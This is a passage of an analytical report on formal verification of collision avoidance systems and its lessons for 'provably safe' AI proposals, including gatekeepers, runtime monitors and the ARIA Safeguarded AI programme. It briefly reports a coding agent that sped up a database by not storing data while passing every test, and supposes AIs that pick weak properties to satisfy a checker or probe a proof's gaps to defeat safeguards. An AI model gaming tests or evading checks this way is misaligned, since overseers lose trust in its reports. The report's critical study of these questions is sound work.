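One option was to build the safe regions into the optimization, with a prohibitive penalty for any advisory outside its region. This would change the table without adding anything to the onboard software. But someone would have to choose the size of the penalty, and the system would still interpolate scores between cutpoints, where an unsafe advisory could get the best score.

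Another was a final check in the style of ModelPlex, which would replace an unsafe advisory just before the pilot received it. This gives the strongest guarantee because it covers interpolation and online costs as well as the table, but it also adds a decision-making component to the system. With the original safe regions, the check would overrule the table at about 15 billion cutpoints, including many where a later advisory would have resolved the encounter. Pilots would probably get more alerts and stronger ones. At the unresolvable points, the check would have no safe advisory to switch to.

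The safe regions could also be added as another online cost, alongside those for nearness to the ground and coordination. This would fit most easily into the existing software, but the designers would have to choose the size of the new cost and study how it interacts with the others. If another cost could outweigh it, the guarantee would no longer hold.

It is unclear whether the developers adopted any of these schemes.

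### Networks where they match the table

A different approach is to take the score table as the standard of correct behaviour and prove that a smaller program reproduces it. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposes a hybrid that uses neural networks where they agree with the table and an extract of the table elsewhere.

The input space is divided into boxes whose corners are neighbouring cutpoints in the lookup table. A box passes if every advisory the network could issue inside it matches one that the table gives at a corner. DeepPoly, a fast tool that over-approximates the network's outputs, settled most boxes in about 15 minutes. Two exact tools, Reluplex and Planet, then took 48 to 63 hours to check the rest. In flight, a small program checks whether the current state lies in a box that failed, and if so, the system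 uses the table instead of the network.

The full input space has about 37 billion boxes, which the team reduced to 304,000 by fixing the aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and assuming the aircraft had already lost vertical separation. They argue that this is usually the worst case, because slower aircraft get similar advisories. This argument may be reasonable, but it doesn't prove the result for other speeds.

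Agreement with the table is also a weaker requirement than it sounds. In 87 per cent of the boxes, the table gives only one advisory, so a network must give that advisory to pass. In the others, the network may give any of the advisories that the table lists at the box's corners. If the table advises a strong left turn at one corner and a strong right turn at another, either is acceptable anywhere in the box.

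*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two best designs used about 122 and 218 megabytes of memory for the networks, plus 162 and 39 kilobytes for the table extracts. That is 3 to 6 per cent of the 4 gigabytes that the original tables need on board, though extracts for all speeds would be larger. The network sizes are hard to reconcile with the 3 megabytes reported for the 45 prototype networks, which have a similar structure.

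Without the extracts, the networks chose the table's advisory about 95 per cent of the time. This average is misleadingly high, because the table gives no alert in about 95 per cent of states beyond 10,000 feet. Damour and colleagues found that accuracy fell at short range, where a wrong turn matters most.

### Rounding the inputs

Proving properties over whole boxes of inputs is slow. Christensen and colleagues avoided this by rounding every input to the nearest grid point before the network runs. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so they ran it on every one and stored the right advisory wherever the network's was wrong. They built such systems for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS and published the code.

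| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Inputs the networks get right | 99.65 per cent | 97.77 per cent |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories, one byte each | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The calculation in the last row undermines the case for using networks in these two systems. Once the inputs are rounded, the software needs only one advisory per grid point, and listing them takes less memory than the networks and their corrections. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 gigabytes of the ACAS Xu table, but that table covers far more states and stores scores rather than advisories. They estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VerticalCAS system to about 20 MiB. A list using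 half a byte per advisory, which is enough for nine choices, would take about 17 MiB.

Compression would matter more for the full ACAS Xu, which they estimate at about 1.2 billion states for each part of the table. Even there, neural networks may not be necessary. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) represents the tables as graphs of yes-or-no tests that share their common parts. This reduces memory use without changing any advisory, and a tool can check properties of the whole graph and produce exact counterexamples.

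HorizontalCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, about 9 degrees apart, so rounding to the nearest value can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 20,000 feet away, a shift that large moves its apparent position almost 1,600 feet sideways, three times the radius of the NMAC zone. The original design interpolates between grid points to avoid such jumps. A closed-loop proof can take the rounding into account, as Bak and Tran's does, but Christensen and colleagues prove only that the advisories match the table at the grid points. If the table contains a fault like the "do not climb" advisory in run 13, an exact copy will contain it too.

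### What certification asks beyond a proof

A theorem is only part of the evidence a regulator considers when approving a product. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to trace each requirement through the design to the source code and the program on the flight computer. They must review and test each step, and must do more of this work when a software failure could do more harm. At Level A, the strictest level, tests must show that every condition in the code can independently change the outcome of its decision.

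Under DO-333, the standard's formal methods supplement, developers can replace some of the reviews and tests with a proof. They have to justify that the method is sound and that its assumptions hold for the product. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because a proof about source code may not cover the compiler or the processor. The verified C code for decoding aircraft positions suits this process well, since it has a precise specification and a proof that the code meets it.

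Neural networks fit the existing certification process badly. No requirement corresponds to an individual weight, and testing every line of a network's code proves little because the program performs the same multiplications for almost any input. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have reconciled machine learning with the process only up to level C, the middle of five levels, for uses such as recognizing runway signs.

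The new standard meant to fill this gap is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee began work on it in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation at an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), issued in June 2026, lists ED-324 among standards under development, and Christensen and colleagues still called it forthcoming that August. It is unclear whether it has been published since. EUROCAE also plans a report of supporting information and an analysis of gaps concerning reinforcement learning, both due in June 2027.

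In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) used ACAS Xu as a trial case for the draft. They applied the draft by writing an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. Some of them sat on the committee, but they stress that the argument is their own reading of an unfinished text, so it doesn't show that a regulator would accept the design.

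The earlier assurance case by Damour and colleagues has 120 elements and depends on the central claim that software reproducing the tables meets its requirements, since the authorities have accepted the tables as part of the standard. The team considered the objection that matching standardized data might not be enough, and answered it with simulations comparing the hybrid with the original tables. Those simulations can reveal harm done by the compression, but not a fault in the tables themselves, which would affect both systems equally.

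Christensen and colleagues make a similar argument to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which asks developers in draft guidance to limit how much worse a network may perform on new inputs. They put this limit at zero because they tested every possible input. The zero limit is correct for the rounded inputs, but the tests do not show whether rounding is acceptable in flight.

### The links that stay open

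| Measure | What it secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | The proof permits every advisory | Motion, pilots, sensors, and states with no safe advisory |
| Prediction monitor | Safety until the next check, despite limited deviations | Larger deviations |
| Networks backed by the table | Advisories match those at nearby cutpoints | Whether the table is safe |
| Rounded inputs | Developers can check every advisory the software can issue | The effect of rounding on the flight |
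| DO-178C and DO-333 | The program meets its written requirements | Whether those requirements keep aircraft apart |

Most of these measures don't detect sensor error, because a monitor usually reads the same instruments as the controller. In the earlier altitude-error example, the intruder appears to be 200 feet above the ownship but is really 300 feet above. A controller monitor would approve the climb that leads to an NMAC. A model monitor would probably miss the error too, because it compares successive readings, and a constant 100-foot error doesn't change the difference between them.

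## What do these gaps imply for provable safety in AI systems?

A proof that an AI system is safe would depend on the same things as a proof about collision avoidance, and most of them would be harder to get right for a general-purpose system. Few of the aviation failures came from a mistaken proof. More often, the model left out something that mattered, such as a pilot who disobeys, or the proved property was too narrow to prevent a collision. AI can now do much of the work of verification by writing long computer-checked proofs, but this doesn't correct an incomplete model or a property that is too narrow.

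### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches human experts at nearly every task. Their plan relies on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would check each program's proof and run the program only if the proof is valid. The same rule would apply to drones, DNA synthesizers and data centres, so even a hostile AGI could not use them for a forbidden purpose.

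Nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker with only 300 lines of Python code. People would still be in charge of the specification, with help from AI.

The plan mostly avoids verifying large neural networks, whose workings its proponents consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI tools would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached. Engineers working on ACAS Xu proposed the reverse, replacing a table that a program can check entry by entry with neural networks that approximate it.

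The argument that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI starts from Gödel's completeness theorem. If a statement is true in every model of a set of axioms, it has a proof from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of states must violate it, and a hostile AGI may find that sequence. This reasoning holds if the axioms describe the computer completely. Once the computer controls something in the world, the axioms also have to describe pilots, sensors or patients. A proof may then be missing only because of a violation that is impossible or harmless in practice, like the many ACAS X counterexamples that a later advisory could resolve. A proof also can't rule out violations that involve something the axioms omit.

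Tegmark has also based a policy proposal on the claim. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he suggests making it illegal to have AGI without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds, much as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

### A guarantee relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a more careful claim. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee derived from three parts, each of which can be more or less rigorous.

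| Part | Collision avoidance equivalent | Weakest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model: how the system's outputs affect the world | Equations of motion, with limits on the pilot and intruder | 0: no model | 5: the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification: which effects are acceptable | No NMAC | 0: no specification | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
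| Verifier: evidence that the system meets the specification in the model | A theorem prover or reachability tool | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable only with enough computing. For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above, which at least bounds how much of the system's behaviour it has not yet covered.

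Every such guarantee is relative to the world model, and a footnote gives a simple way to allow for errors in it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

In a 40-second encounter with one step per second, an ε of one in 1,000 gives a guarantee of only 96 per cent. The simulated controllers of von Essen and Giannakopoulou had about 2.5 NMACs per 10,000 dangerous encounters, and to guarantee that rate, ε would have to be about one in 160,000. With that same ε, a system that acts once a second for a whole day would have a guarantee of only 58 per cent. This is a lower bound, and many errors in a model do no harm. Still, a model has to be very accurate for a guarantee over a long run to be worth much, and somebody has to measure ε.

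Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft controllers as a case where engineers can write an adequate world model by hand, and they put such models at level 4 or 5. The collision avoidance models seem closer to level 3, which requires a full audit by human experts. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law, and nobody has derived a pilot's five-second response from physics.

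### Safeguarded AI changes course

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple founded the programme, and Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, now directs it. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for using powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

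The programme has since narrowed its demonstrations. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it cancelled a project to train specialized AI for the workflow because ordinary frontier models were likely to gain the necessary abilities anyway. It moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. In 2026 the programme also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

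ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to model physical systems, and some earlier projects in that area are continuing. But the programme ends in 2027, and its first demonstrations will be in software, where the world model is easiest to write. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2026 search of six databases that found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for the whole plan of an AI agent built on a language model. Runtime monitoring was the most mature method, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons.

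### Can a model be incomplete and still sound?

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, while AI threats are about the physical world. NASA's engineers verified that bugs would not make the Perseverance Mars lander's software fail. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only around 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 per cent to 40. The fatal collisions at Überlingen and near Washington fit this pattern, since TCAS II worked as designed in both.

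Dickson adds that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model, and that nobody could collect the data needed to start such a model. Predicting how a new virus affects a person, for example, would require simulating a whole human body, perhaps for years.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model has to be sound but not exact. To show that a virus can't infect people, for example, it would be enough to check that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. This check is an over-approximation, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a human body. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, had compared the biology needed for such proposals to a thousand years of progress.

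The collision avoidance proofs support Ammann's general point. Jeannin and colleagues only had to set limits on a pilot's delay and acceleration, not predict what the pilot would do. But those limits are claims about real pilots, and in the Boston data 24 per cent of responses to climb advisories went in the wrong direction. A model that included these pilots would be sound, but in a close encounter almost no advisory would be provably safe. A sound model is therefore useful only if it excludes some behaviour, and someone needs evidence that the excluded behaviour won't happen.

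That evidence is especially hard to get for human reactions. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and Ammann doesn't claim to have one. She considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and proposes it for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well. She also denies that it promises "100% safety", so Dickson's description of advocates who expect failure rates of zero fits Tegmark and Omohundro much better than it fits her.

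Omohundro defends the stronger position in a comment on Dickson's essay. He argues that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable, and that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everyday phenomena. The first argument is good, but the aviation record gives little support to the second, because none of the failures came from unknown physics. Near Washington, for example, engineers understood the altimeter error, but nobody had compared it with the space between the aircraft.

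Another participant in that discussion asks how to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. The program might send only ordinary requests and still trigger one, so the proof would have to cover every machine it could reach. Omohundro's stated aim is only to protect computers, cryptography and other infrastructure from attack. That is more realistic, but securing those systems doesn't make an AI that attacks them safe.

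### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson also points out that a buyer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. The wiring may differ from the design, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, backed by tamper-resistant hardware.

Authentication would be valuable because it could prove that a device runs the verified program. But a device like the faulty transponder in the Washington helicopter could pass an identity check and still send wrong data or no data.

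A conditional proof applies only while its conditions are true, so checking them during operation is part of the safety argument. Another comment on Ammann's reply therefore goes too far in arguing that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. A stronger objection is that monitors can detect some departures from the model too late for the system to respond.

### Gaps that would grow

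The specification for collision avoidance is about as simple as a specification can be, with two distances defining a near mid-air collision (NMAC), yet researchers disagreed about what to prove. Most of the counterexamples in the ACAS X table disappeared once researchers allowed a later advisory to correct an earlier one. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties turned out to require the wrong behaviour.

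A general AI system would need a definition of harm, a concept that Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge is vague and depends on context. They suggest measurable substitutes but warn that these can fail when a system optimizes for them. On von Essen and Giannakopoulou's finer grids, optimization similarly improved the score at the expense of safety.

AI can help write specifications, but not yet reliably. On one benchmark reported by Dantas and colleagues, language models correctly translated between 24.8 and 34.2 per cent of plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language. Their review covers work since 2022, so the newest models may do better. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by stopping it from storing data. The database still passed every test because none checked whether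 data was stored.

The world model would grow even more, because an AI agent may read any document, run any program and talk to anyone. Each ACAS Xu network, by contrast, has only five numerical inputs, and the aircraft obey equations that engineers have used for centuries. If AI learns the world model from data, the model's average accuracy is a poor guide to safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews how errors in observation, memory or prediction can lead to unsafe decisions and then persist when the system updates itself.

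*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives a general reason why proof can't close this gap. Proving that a model includes everything relevant would require a formal description of the world to compare it with, and that description would be another model. The paper allows an exception if people explicitly limit both what they want and which part of the world counts. Collision avoidance comes close to meeting that condition, but its models still omitted sensor errors and crews who disobeyed advisories.

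Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but the AI's model could be impossible for people to audit. They acknowledge that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when the model has to include people.

Collision avoidance and AI safety might differ most in whether anyone is trying to make the system fail. Engineers can reasonably accept a counterexample that real traffic almost never produces, because pilots aren't looking for holes in the proof. A capable AI, or a person using one, might search for exactly that case. Random gusts almost never triggered the failures of the neural network that steered an airship, but an opponent who controlled the wind could trigger them at will. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that this is a strong argument for proof over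 testing. But an opponent also makes an incomplete model more dangerous, because they can look for whatever the model omits.

Ammann proposes one defence against an AI that hides something harmful in a correct answer. The verifier would also require proof that the answer is the only correct one, so the AI could only give that answer or decline. This would suit some mathematical problems but rarely a controller, because there are often several safe actions.

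### Gaps that might shrink

Some AI systems would be easier to verify than an aircraft. A program that only processes data doesn't rely on physical sensors such as an altimeter, and its designers can specify its environment exactly. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with properties such as "nobody can log in without valid credentials", which are much easier to define than harm. HACMS, a US military research programme, put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. According to Ammann's thesis, the verified parts withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

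Many AI systems, such as those that write code or propose drugs, can also decline to act when the verifier finds no proof, though some useful work is lost. A collision avoidance system has no action that is always safe, because giving no advice can be as deadly as giving bad advice. An AI that runs a power grid has the same problem, since stopping could itself cause harm.

The gap between a proof and the running code could shrink the most. Researchers can now verify the compiled program instead of an idealized version, although neural networks running on parallel hardware remain difficult to verify. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has bounded rounding errors, as one way to get proofs that also hold for the deployed network.

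### What the aviation proofs achieved

A more favourable reading of the aviation record is that verification found real faults before they reached passengers. Proofs exposed the timing error in the ACAS X table and led to a better standard for position reports, and Bak and Tran's search found collisions that random simulation had missed.

Explicit assumptions also showed where to look for failures. In 1997, Lygeros and Lynch stated in their TCAS theorem that pilots were assumed to obey, and they listed a pilot who disobeys as a case for future work. The Überlingen collision happened five years later. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. The aviation cases support this, although stating an assumption did not lead anyone to act on it in time.

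The same record counts against the claim that proof is the only path to safety. Mid-air collisions have become far rarer since 1970, partly thanks to TCAS II. Testing, monitoring and accident investigation achieved this, although nobody has proved that TCAS II prevents every avoidable NMAC. Tegmark and Omohundro could fairly answer that aircraft don't try to collide, and that these methods may not be enough for an AI system that tries to defeat its safeguards.

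### Proofs by the million lines

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help find proofs, and it has. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. For comparison, Kouskoulas and colleagues' library of proofs about turning aircraft has about 40,000 lines. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, but no human team could have written 180 million lines.

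Formal proofs have become easier for individuals to produce too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier AI model can verify a paper in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three of the papers were later retracted over a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code.

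The following table considers whether proofs at this price would have prevented the main aviation failures.

| Failure | Would cheap proofs have helped? |
|---|---|
| Timing error in the ACAS X run 13 table | Yes. Engineers could have checked every version, including the space between cutpoints |
| Gap of half a bin in position decoding | Yes. A proof attempt found it |
| ACAS Xu networks that turn aircraft into an intruder's path | Yes, if someone asked about whole flights instead of single advisories |
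| No reversal at Überlingen | Only if the model included a crew that disobeyed |
| No advisory below 900 feet near Washington | No. TCAS II met its requirements |
| Altimeter error larger than the space between routes | No. Someone had to notice that the two numbers conflicted |

Proofs that take little effort can help indirectly even when the assumptions are the problem. Julian and Kochenderfer widened the limits on the pilot's acceleration until their proof failed, which showed how much the result depended on those limits. If each proof takes almost no effort, engineers can do this for every assumption. They might learn, for instance, that a system tolerates a pilot delay of six seconds but not seven. They would then know what to measure in flight, though the measuring would be as slow and expensive as before.

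In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) see the same shift in software verification. They describe how an Anthropic engineer used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalize a software toolkit, which led to 16 bug fixes. They welcome this as a way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't show that the code is correct. They write that the bottleneck is now the specification, the model and the choice of assumptions. Ammann likewise expects trust to concentrate in these parts, and ARIA is funding tools to help people audit them.

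If proofs take little effort to produce, people may even be misled more easily. An AI that has to deliver a proof could choose a weak property or a convenient model, and the checker would accept the result. Some human-written models already have this problem, and only someone who reads them will notice it. Examples are the roundabout model and the "safeable" model of ACAS X, in which a stopped run counts as safe.

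### Five questions for a safety claim

The aviation cases suggest what to ask when someone claims that an AI system is provably safe:

1. Which property did they prove? The ACAS Xu networks satisfied a rule about an intruder straight ahead that applied less than 0.7 seconds before an NMAC.
2. In which model? The roundabout was safe for perpendicular flight paths and unsafe at other angles.
3. From which starting states? HorizontalCAS passed when the nearest intruder ahead started 11,600 feet away and failed at 10,000.
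4. For which code? Bak and Tran's proof covers a controller that rounds its inputs, not the original networks.
5. Who checks the assumptions in operation? Near Washington, nobody acted on 730 days of missing broadcasts from one helicopter.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* is a suitable test case for claims of provable safety. Besides aircraft, it considers a cruise control system in which a neural network sets a car's acceleration behind another car. If the network passes the paper's check, the theorem guarantees safety for a trip of any length, an advance over methods whose guarantees last only seconds.

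The property is that the distance to the car in front always stays above zero. It doesn't cover a collision from behind, and a car that always braked as hard as possible would satisfy it.

The model has one lane, and the car in front never changes speed. In this model, two cars travelling at the same speed are safe however close they are, because the gap between them never changes. Suppose both travel at 30 metres per second with a gap of two metres. If the front car brakes hard and the other brakes equally hard a tenth of a second later, the second car travels three metres further before stopping, so they collide. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover braking by the car in front, which is the most obvious danger on a motorway.

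The guarantee also covers only starting states from which the car can still avoid a crash. If another driver cuts in at close range, the car may no longer be in one of those states. The theorem assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, so the car's software needs a separate argument about rounding.

The formula that the paper checks the network against could also run in the car as a monitor. It would reject dangerous accelerations, but it assumes the front car's speed is constant. A separate monitor would have to detect when the front car brakes, and the car behind would need to keep enough distance to respond to the warning.
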